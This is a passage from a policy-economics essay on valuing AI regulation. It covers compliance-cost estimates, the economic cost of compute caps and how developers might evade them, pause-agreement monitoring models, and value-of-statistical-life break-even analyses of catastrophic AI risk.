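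Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of the payments company Pundi X, said a company could spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even if 15 companies each spent the higher amount, the total would be about $12 million, well below the $100 million threshold. The department still classified the rule as significant.

An hours estimate also assumes that companies comply. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) put the maximum penalty for failing to report at a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine would do little to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term would presumably deter its executives.

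### Asking language models for the hours

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, estimated compliance costs differently. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies covered by the Californian and federal rules and estimate the hours needed. He had good reason to distrust official figures. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and that another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high.

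| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department, reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources. Claude's and Grok's answers mostly fit that conclusion, but ChatGPT's first-year figures don't. They are below the official estimate for the reporting rule, mostly below it for automated decisions, and range from below to above it for risk assessments. For later years, all three models' estimates were higher than California's.

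The comparison is also uneven. California's 120 hours exclude work that companies already had to do, while a model playing a compliance officer may well have counted all the work. The official figure of 333 hours per company for the reporting rule is 5,000 hours divided by 15 companies, the most the department thought the rule would cover. If the rule covered only five, the figure would be 1,000 hours per company, close to Claude's 1,140.

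Rinehart's ten-year totals appear to be about ten times too high because of an arithmetical error. California's risk assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and between $31 million and $62 million in each later year. At his 2% discount rate, ten years of these costs have a present value of roughly $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, but he gives $4 billion to $7 billion. For automated decisions, the same calculation gives about $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion, but he gives $18 billion to $28 billion. His totals for the case in which every covered company has to comply at official wages are also about ten times too high.

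Rinehart describes the models' estimates as a gut check, which seems about right. A model can suggest tasks that an agency forgot, such as staff training, and the agency can then ask companies how long those tasks take. But the estimates are not yet ready for an official analysis. He did not compare them with hours that companies recorded, and for the reporting rule the highest estimate was four times the lowest. A better test would compare the models' estimates with company records for rules already in force, preferably rules too recent to be in the models' training data.

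### Evaluations

A 2024 estimate put the cost of evaluating a model at about $235,000. At the Californian wage for software developers, that pays for nearly 2,600 hours of work, or about five people for three months. There seems to be no reliable public figure for a full evaluation of a frontier model in 2026. The cost would probably be higher, because current models can carry out long tasks on their own, and evaluators need more time and compute to find out what they can do. Twenty people working for three months would cost roughly $940,000 in wages alone at the same rate, and specialists in biology or cybersecurity would charge more.

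An agency could get better cost figures fairly easily by asking developers and outside evaluators for their invoices. It should record the costs of staff time, compute and outside experts separately, because they will change at different rates. Compute gets cheaper, for example, while experts may become more expensive if every developer has to hire them at once. But even a $10 million evaluation would be cheap compared with the possible cost of holding back a model until it is finished.

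### Lost and delayed uses

To illustrate the cost of delay, suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the growth of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, and a compute cap keeps AI's contribution to output one year behind. Output would then be about 0.5% lower in every year the lag lasted, a loss of about $150 billion a year. Over ten years, the loss would total about $1.5 trillion, before discounting and ignoring growth in the economy.

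The result depends heavily on the assumption that all of AI's contribution to growth comes from the newest models. Under a cap, companies could keep finding uses for older models. If those uses accounted for four-fifths of the contribution, the loss would fall to $30 billion a year. An analyst could get some evidence on the split by measuring how quickly paying customers switch to a new model and how much more they get done with it.

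The length of the lag matters just as much. If the cap stopped AI's contribution instead of delaying it by a year, the loss would grow by $150 billion each year, reach $1.5 trillion in the tenth year and total about $8.25 trillion. A permanent cap that developers could not evade might cause a loss of this size, whereas one that eroded quickly would cost much less but protect less.

The 0.5 points are a guess, and the loss is proportional to them. Output is also an incomplete measure of what people would lose, because it leaves out most of a cure's value to the patient and barely counts free services. The illustration also doesn't subtract anything for disasters that the cap prevents or for what safety researchers learn during the delay.

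Under the same assumptions, if mandatory evaluation delayed every new model by 30 days, the delay would cost roughly $12 billion a year, far more than the tests themselves. But if companies already wait that long voluntarily under the June 2026 executive order, making the wait mandatory would add almost no cost.

### Evasion and relocation

Barnett describes three ways a developer could try to get round a cap. It could split one large training run across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. It could buy smuggled chips, which leave few financial or supply records. It could also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which may be legal, since a cap on training alone does not limit that.

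Training a model in secret to evade a cap is likely to be slower and more expensive than training it openly, and it reduces the cap's benefits. An analyst can't observe evasion directly but can estimate how many chips are unaccounted for by subtracting those found in known data centres from the total produced. Barnett writes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so the number produced is relatively easy to establish. A growing gap would be a warning, though it would not show what anyone was doing with the missing chips.

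A company might instead move its training to a country without a cap. The first country would lose jobs, tax revenue and data centres, which all appear in ordinary economic statistics. Much of that loss would be another country's gain, so an analysis of national effects would show a much larger cost than an analysis of worldwide effects. The effect on safety would be the same in both analyses, because a dangerous model could do harm no matter where its developer trained it. Researchers may leave too. According to Barnett, relatively few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI. Their scarcity makes it harder for a government to recruit them in secret, but it also means a few departures could matter.

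### Enforcement

California expected to spend very little on enforcement. Behnke and colleagues allowed for half of one analyst's time, about $63,000 a year, to review documents from more than 52,000 businesses. With that budget, an agency could read only a fraction of the documents.

A compute cap would need much more. The regime Barnett describes, based on the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, would move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict some research. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly about their work. An agency can estimate salary and equipment costs from comparable programmes, but it would struggle to put a price on leaked trade secrets or on research that scientists avoid because they are unsure whether it is legal.

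The cost would also depend on how much governments trusted the monitoring. Barnett writes that if they did not trust it, they might, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm the shutdown. People would then lose the use of existing models as well as future ones, and the cost of delay would be far higher than in the $150 billion illustration.

### How a cap erodes

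It is very uncertain how quickly better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett gives. The highest is a factor of 60. At the threefold rate, it would take a little over six years before a run at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what now takes 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's limit. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take about 20 months. An agency that did not know the rate could not say how long the cap would protect anyone.

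A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), past advances have mostly helped large training runs, so capabilities could stagnate if training runs stopped growing. The historical rate of progress would then overstate how fast a cap loses its effect. But researchers who could no longer use more compute might put more effort into small runs and find improvements that nobody has had much reason to look for.

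While a cap on operations stays fixed, better and cheaper chips let more people reach it and make a secret run quicker. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the danger of secret runs during a pause agreed by two countries, one six months behind the other. Neither may improve its models, but both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to match the leader's halted models. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

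Monitoring has to become more intense to make up for this. In Gan's model, it must produce at least ξ/*w* detections a month to deter cheating, where *w* is the number of months available for a response and ξ measures the temptation to cheat. Gan gives a country a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an answer and 1.0 if both race. The temptation is then

ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

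As the time to respond shrinks from 12 months to 5.7 over two years, monitoring has to become about twice as intense, from about 0.032 required detections a month to 0.067.

Each country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At Gan's assumed price of 27 per unit of monitoring intensity, 1.5 buys 0.056 detections a month, which is enough only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, after which the agreement is no longer worth its cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would not sign.

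These dates are illustrative, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide some of the payoffs. A different assumption about what a cheater gains could also change the result. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the halted models, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting, so the follower benefits only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. An analysis that multiplied the first year's enforcement budget by the number of years would underestimate the cost of any pause during which chips kept accumulating. Limiting chip production would slow that accumulation, but it would also impose costs on everyone who uses chips for other purposes.

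### Revision and repeal

Governments would have to keep lowering a cap as it became less effective, and each revision could require another analysis, with its own delay. If they repealed the cap, they could dismiss the inspectors, but they would not recover most of the money spent on monitoring equipment.

After repeal, developers would make up some of the lost time because they would have more chips than when they stopped. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a slowdown that would make a developer finish 18 months' worth of progress 7.5 months late if its compute stayed constant. The same equations give a delay of about four months if its compute doubles every six months. In Gan's version of the model, a developer that stopped completely for the first 12 months would finish about five months late.

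If that is right, a temporary cap costs less and gains less time than its length suggests. A company that resumed with much more compute would also improve its models faster than before, which could be dangerous in itself. The calculation assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate while they can't train better models with them. An agency could test this by watching chip orders after the cap took effect. If orders fell, the delay would be longer.

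### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

Critics often say that AI rules protect the largest companies from competition, partly because some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. By California's higher estimates, the risk assessments and automated-decision rules together would cost a company almost $40,000 in the first year. That is 0.14% of revenue for a company with $28 million in sales and a negligible share for a company a thousand times larger.

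A compute cap could also protect the companies that already own the largest models. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave those models in use but bar newcomers from building any as large.

Supporters of AI rules reply that thresholds exempt small companies. The Commerce Department found that every company covered by its reporting rule was a well-resourced technology company. Reporting would take each one 333 hours a year and cost it roughly $34,000, less than the price of two H100 chips. Newcomers must already pay for thousands of those chips, so the cost of reporting is unlikely to stop them.

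Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, disputes this on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. She argues that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and still miss high-performing models. Aguirre's counting rule for fine-tuned models would add to the burden on open-source developers.

Another reply is that a cap stops the leading companies first, while their rivals can keep improving until they reach it. Gan's model describes this catching up between countries. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so it slows down as it gets closer, but it still catches up with a halted leader in a year. Rival companies would probably catch up in a similar way if the cap were above the best existing models, as Aguirre's might be. A cap below those models would stop the rivals before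 they caught up. A regulator worried about competition would therefore prefer a cap above existing models, or would have to make the owners of those models give competitors access on fair terms.

Large companies have supported some of the proposed rules, which critics take as a sign that the rules benefit those companies. This support is weak evidence, because a company worried about safety would also support the rules. Market shares, prices and the number of new developers before and after a rule would be better evidence.

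### When a weak duty lowers safety

A rule can also make AI less safe by changing who does the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for uses such as medical screening. The developer first brings the system to some level of safety, and the specialist can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each further safety improvement costs more than the last.

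A numerical example using their formulas shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose revenue is 4 times the product's final safety level, the two companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit of safety, so the product reaches level 2. Each company then earns 4 in revenue, spends 1 and keeps 3.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. The developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The developer then keeps its whole share of the revenue, 3.2, which is better than 3. The specialist's profit falls to 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule was intended to raise safety but lowers it from 2 to 1.6.

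If the regulator instead sets a minimum for both companies, requiring the developer to reach 1.2 and the finished product to reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and keeps 3.36. The product is safer and both companies earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other. This example keeps the revenue split fixed. In the full model, the companies bargain over the split, and Laufer and colleagues still find that the weak rule backfires across a wide range of settings.

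The model is a limited guide to catastrophic risk. It treats safety as a single quantity that customers will pay for, but customers may pay little to prevent harm to strangers. It also leaves out accidents inside the developer's own laboratory. A compute cap or a mandatory evaluation would apply to the developer, so this kind of backfiring mainly threatens laws that regulate the uses of AI and exempt the companies that build the models. If an agency estimated the cost of such a law by multiplying hours by wages, and assumed that developers would not change their behavior, it would record the requirement of 1.6 as an improvement.

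## How can the prevention of an unprecedented catastrophe be valued?

US agencies already put a dollar value on preventing deaths. An analyst could use that value in a simple break-even calculation of how much a rule would have to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to justify its costs. Whether the rule would achieve that reduction is a separate question, and for a compute cap it is much harder to answer.

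### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Nobody in the group is paying to save a known person, and EPA warns that the figure does not show what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death.

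Economists either ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death or study the choices they make. These choices include buying smoke detectors and safer cars, but economists mostly study wages. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,400 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are accepting $14 million per statistical death. Of the 26 studies behind EPA's standard figure, 21 compare wages with risks and five use surveys. Wage studies can mislead because workers may misjudge the danger, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people do.

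Two US departments currently value a statistical life at about $14 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central figure of $14.1 million for 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The health department took its original range from a review of the research and updates it for inflation and rising incomes.

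### The break-even calculation

A break-even analysis uses this value to work backwards from a rule's cost:

required risk reduction per year = yearly cost / (deaths × value per life)

Suppose a compute cap costs $50 billion a year and each life is valued at $13 million, a little below the current figures. If the catastrophe would kill one million people, preventing it would be worth $13 trillion. To break even, the cap would have to lower the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 50 billion / 13 trillion, or about 0.38 percentage points (1 in 260). If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, the required reduction would be about 0.0012 percentage points (1 in 86,000).

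The number of deaths affects the result far more than the value assigned to each life. Replacing $13 million with the health department's low or high estimate would change the required reduction for a million deaths to 0.76 or 0.23 points. That is a threefold range, while the two death tolls, one million and 330 million, differ by a factor of 330. Counting foreigners would lower the requirement further, since at the American value, eight billion deaths would require a reduction about 24 times smaller than 330 million would. An analyst who counted them would have to choose a value for people in poorer countries, who can pay less for safety. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* offers separate values for the United States, the European Union, income groups and the world.

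A regulator can use the result to rule out some measures. If the yearly chance of a million-death AI catastrophe were only 0.3%, no rule costing $50 billion could break even on that danger alone, because eliminating it would reduce the chance by only 0.3 percentage points, less than the 0.38 needed. For the larger catastrophe, a small reduction would be enough. A cost of $150 billion a year, as in the earlier illustration of delayed growth, would triple the required reductions to about 1.15 and 0.0035 points.

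The formula doesn't estimate whether the cap would work. An analyst could estimate this by starting with the probability of the catastrophe and subtracting the risk from every route the cap leaves open. Suppose the yearly chance of a million-death catastrophe is 1%, half of that risk comes from models small enough to be legal under the cap, and two-fifths of the remaining half comes from secret or foreign training that the cap would not stop. The cap would then remove 1% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 percentage points of risk, slightly less than the reduction needed to justify it. With the same two fractions and a 0.1% yearly chance that everyone dies, it would remove 0.03 percentage points, about 25 times the reduction needed. People who study evasion or algorithmic progress can at least debate each fraction.

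The formula also assumes that the cap prevents the catastrophe permanently, but the cap might only postpone it. For rules that lengthen lives by a known number of years, the health department uses a value per year of life, which Kearsley puts at $611,000 with a 3% discount rate. If a cap delayed the deaths of 330 million people by one year, the delay would be worth about $200 trillion, multiplied by the probability that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. A one-year cost of $50 billion would break even at a probability of about 0.025%. For a million deaths, the probability would have to be about 8%. To justify the same cost, a measure that only delays the catastrophe therefore needs a probability roughly twenty times higher than one that prevents it, unless somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer.

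### The case that governments already spend too little

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do, even when it counts only Americans, and mostly those alive today. On their account, governments don't need to consider the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as some supporters of strict AI rules do.

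Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and takes its probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. He gets the AI figure by multiplying two estimates, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then destroys humanity's long-term prospects. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk for the century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would be about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

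Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On their assumptions, a reduction of that size would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transportation department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, as if every death would otherwise come at the end of the decade, lowers their value to $646 billion. Counting only people alive in 2025 lowers it further to $517 billion, which still exceeds the package's expected cost.

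Most of these choices work against their conclusion. With the department's main figure for that year ($11.8 million), a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The argument depends most on the assumed 0.1-point reduction. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if it achieved half the reduction they assume. They defend the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but they offer it as a judgement and do not derive it from evidence about each measure.

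Analysts can also value pandemic prevention using only past events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Analysts cannot make the same calculation for AI because no AI catastrophe has occurred.

The argument also supports some AI policies better than others. Only about $10 billion of the package would go to AI, for research on safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, but that figure relies on a 2020 estimate and is surely out of date. They do not estimate the cost of a compute cap. They even list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens a government might impose if it cared overwhelmingly about future generations,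 because people alive now could miss out on cures and consumer goods. A supporter of a cap could use their method, but would need separate estimates of what the cap costs and how much risk it removes.

They also point out that measures against the same danger reduce each other's benefits. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that someone trains a dangerous model and that nobody contains it, each with a 10% probability, so the overall risk is 1%. A compute cap that halved the first probability would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If mandatory evaluation had already halved the second, the same cap would reduce it by only 0.25 points. The regulator therefore has to decide which measures are already in the baseline. They add that a 0.1-point reduction costing $1 trillion would cost the United States more than the $646 billion it was worth to Americans, but countries that shared the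 bill under a treaty could all come out ahead.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Shulman and Thornley compare a safety budget with the lives it saves. A compute cap also reduces growth and medical progress, so an analyst needs a way to weigh those losses against the chance that everyone dies. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built simple models for this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which he published in a journal the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

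In the first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones uses the value of a statistical life to calculate that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss from a 1% risk is therefore 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop using the AI when that ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the beginning, and society should never start. Jones describes both risk figures as made up.

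The stopping point depends on γ (gamma), the number economists use to describe how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. With γ at 1, the value of life relative to consumption rises so slowly that society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative extinction risk of 4%.

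Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and assumes the economy would grow 2% a year without AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

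Infinite consumption is worth so little risk because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, death is 0, the average American's life today is 6, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. If life would otherwise stay at 6 forever, people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to reach 7. Ordinary growth would bring them closer to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

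Longer lives do not run into this ceiling. People who expect to live 200 years instead of 100 gain more years of life, which is also what extinction would take from them, so the acceptable risk rises sharply. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% risk and a γ of 2 should reject an AI that only makes people richer, even infinitely richer, but accept one that also halves death rates. Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade therefore matters more to the analysis of a compute cap than any forecast of economic growth.

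Jones models a choice between using AI and never using it, which is starker than the choice most regulators face. He notes that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds the option of a pause and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people get richer even while they wait. Delaying cures by a few months does much less harm than giving them up, but the delay is worthwhile only if the risk falls in the meantime.

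### How much is safety worth?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He then values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the country produces per person in a year.

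His main example assumes a 1% chance of extinction in about ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. In the March 2025 draft, he concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The average justified spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in about two-thirds of the runs, and spending nothing was best in a third, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

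These percentages appear much too high for the risk he assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations seem to count ten years of the spending's effects but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, the same equations justify no spending at a 1% risk and some spending starting at about 2.4%. A 5% risk would justify roughly 8% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%.

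Large spending can still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is higher than Jones's cautious 1%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who trusts those answers can defend spending several percent of GDP. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones says he can't tell anyone exactly what the right number is.

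How much spending would reduce the risk is even less certain than the risk itself. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion package to lower it by at least 0.1 points, over 20 times as much. Some of that gap is reasonable because their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, for which proven measures exist. But neither estimate comes from data, and a difference of that size can change the result of a cost-benefit test from a clear pass to a clear failure. Better evidence on whether evaluations catch dangerous models would help a regulator more than a better estimate of the value of a life.

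### From one worker's risk to everyone's

All of these calculations extend a value that economists inferred mostly from the pay of people in slightly dangerous jobs. EPA says its rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000. Critics can fairly ask whether the value still applies to an event that would kill a whole population.

The usual method of valuing small changes in risk suits the break-even calculation better than one might expect. A cap costing $50 billion a year would cost each American about $150, and to break even in the 330-million case it would have to lower that person's yearly risk by 1.2 in 100,000. Although the catastrophe would be unprecedented, agencies routinely value changes in individual risk of this size. A US Coast Guard memo, for example, translates a value of $13.2 million per statistical life into $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

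The method is unreliable for large changes in risk. It would value a 10-point reduction at $1.3 million per person, which most people could never pay. Jones's models handle this better than simple multiplication because they assume people have limited incomes and value each remaining dollar more as they give up others. But nobody has observed how workers price a one-in-three chance of death, so his most extreme results depend on the shape of an assumed curve.

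The deaths would also happen together, whereas a miner who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects his children and his town to survive him. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel the two cases are different, and accounting for this would make his results more cautious. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths in a catastrophe, noting that EPA and the British Treasury have recommended doing so for cancer deaths. Neither adjustment has an agreed size, and neither includes the people who would never be born, whose value raises separate problems.

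Multiplying 330 million lives by $13 million gives about $4,300 trillion, over 20 times everything American households own. Critics say this proves the method is absurd, since a country cannot lose more than it has, but the total is not a bill or a forecast of lost output. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in discussing climate studies that the value of a statistical life measures how much people value life-saving measures and should not be read as lost GDP. To get a budget, an analyst must multiply the total by a small change in probability. Reducing the risk by 0.0012 percentage points would be worth about $50 billion, which is affordable. By the same formula, a reduction of 0.7 points would be worth the country's entire yearly output, so an analyst should stop trusting the formula well before that.

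The harder objection is that such a large total lets a tiny change in probability justify almost anything. If preventing extinction is worth $4,300 trillion, supporters can justify a $50 billion rule by claiming that it lowers the risk by 1 in 86,000, a change too small for any experiment to detect. Opponents can claim that the cap raises the risk by the same amount, because it delays tools that would defend against AI attacks or drives training into secret laboratories, and that increase would cancel the whole benefit.

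Shulman and Thornley can reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities. A 1.85% risk per decade is far above the level at which regulators usually act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Ord's estimate of 10% per century for AI is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the upper limit. A regulator could compare that risk with the limit without putting a price on a life.

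This reply answers the complaint about small risks, but the claimed reduction can still be too small for anyone to check. The reply also depends on Ord's estimate, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable. They recommend that numerical risk limits inform decisions but not determine them, partly because a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A break-even test gives a rule's supporters a reason to produce high ones. An agency can restrain both sides by making them explain, step by step, how the measure would change the risk, and by applying the same assumptions to every alternative. If a cap and a cheaper evaluation rule both pass only because the loss from extinction is so large, the useful comparison is between the additional risk the cap would remove and its additional cost.

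An agency could also decide that the benefits are too uncertain to price. EPA did this in January 2026 for two common air pollutants, fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said it will still consider lives saved when it sets limits (ABC News, 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that the change amounts to valuing those lives at zero and would undermine the rationale for all health and safety rules.

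The evidence on fine particles is far better than any available on AI catastrophe, so an agency that followed this precedent would not assign a dollar benefit to a compute cap. The summary of its analysis would list $50 billion a year in costs and describe the benefits only in words. The agency could still report a break-even figure beside the cost and ask developers and safety researchers whether the cap could plausibly achieve it.

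## What can an analyst do when the probabilities are unknown?

A break-even calculation shows how much a compute cap would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but someone still has to judge whether the cap would reduce it that much. If the probability of an AI catastrophe is only a guess, that judgement will be a guess too. Some legal scholars think an agency should then use the best guesses available and explain them, while others recommend methods that work without probabilities.

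### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight complained that people confused risk, which can be measured, such as the chance that a house will burn down, with uncertainty, which he called "radically distinct". John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937. He wrote of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He considered the weather only moderately uncertain in this sense, and roulette not uncertain at all. Deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, is a situation in which nobody can give well-founded probabilities.

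Keynes noticed that people have to act even when they don't know the probabilities, and that they cope by assuming the future will resemble the past, trusting current prices, and copying other people's opinions. He had little faith in any of these habits. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) finds the first habit in the argument that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none. An agency that took its probability of catastrophe from a survey of AI researchers would be copying other people's opinions.

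People disagree about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated. There are no past examples to count, and the outcome would depend on how a large number of developers, governments and AI systems reacted to one another. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. Others offer numbers, such as Ord's 10% over a century and the median answers of 5% and 10% in the survey that Jones cites. Much of the dispute is about whether these numbers are rough measurements or only expressions of mood.

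Analysts might also face what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, where they agree that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5% but can't say anything more about it. The bounds are sometimes enough for a decision. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The agency should adopt the rule even without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall, because the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. For a compute cap, credible estimates of costs and benefits vary so widely that the two ranges overlap, so the bounds alone don't show whether the benefits exceed the costs.

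### Does every choice imply a probability?

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea for policymakers because they cannot avoid choosing. He borrows the argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. For example, commuters who say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow still take the train, which they would not do if they thought an attack at all likely.

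The argument also works for a compute cap. Suppose again that a cap costs $50 billion a year and would remove three-tenths of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $13 million, the cap breaks even when the catastrophe has about a 1.3% chance of happening each year. An official who rejects the cap because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 1.3%, and one who adopts it is acting as if the chance were higher.

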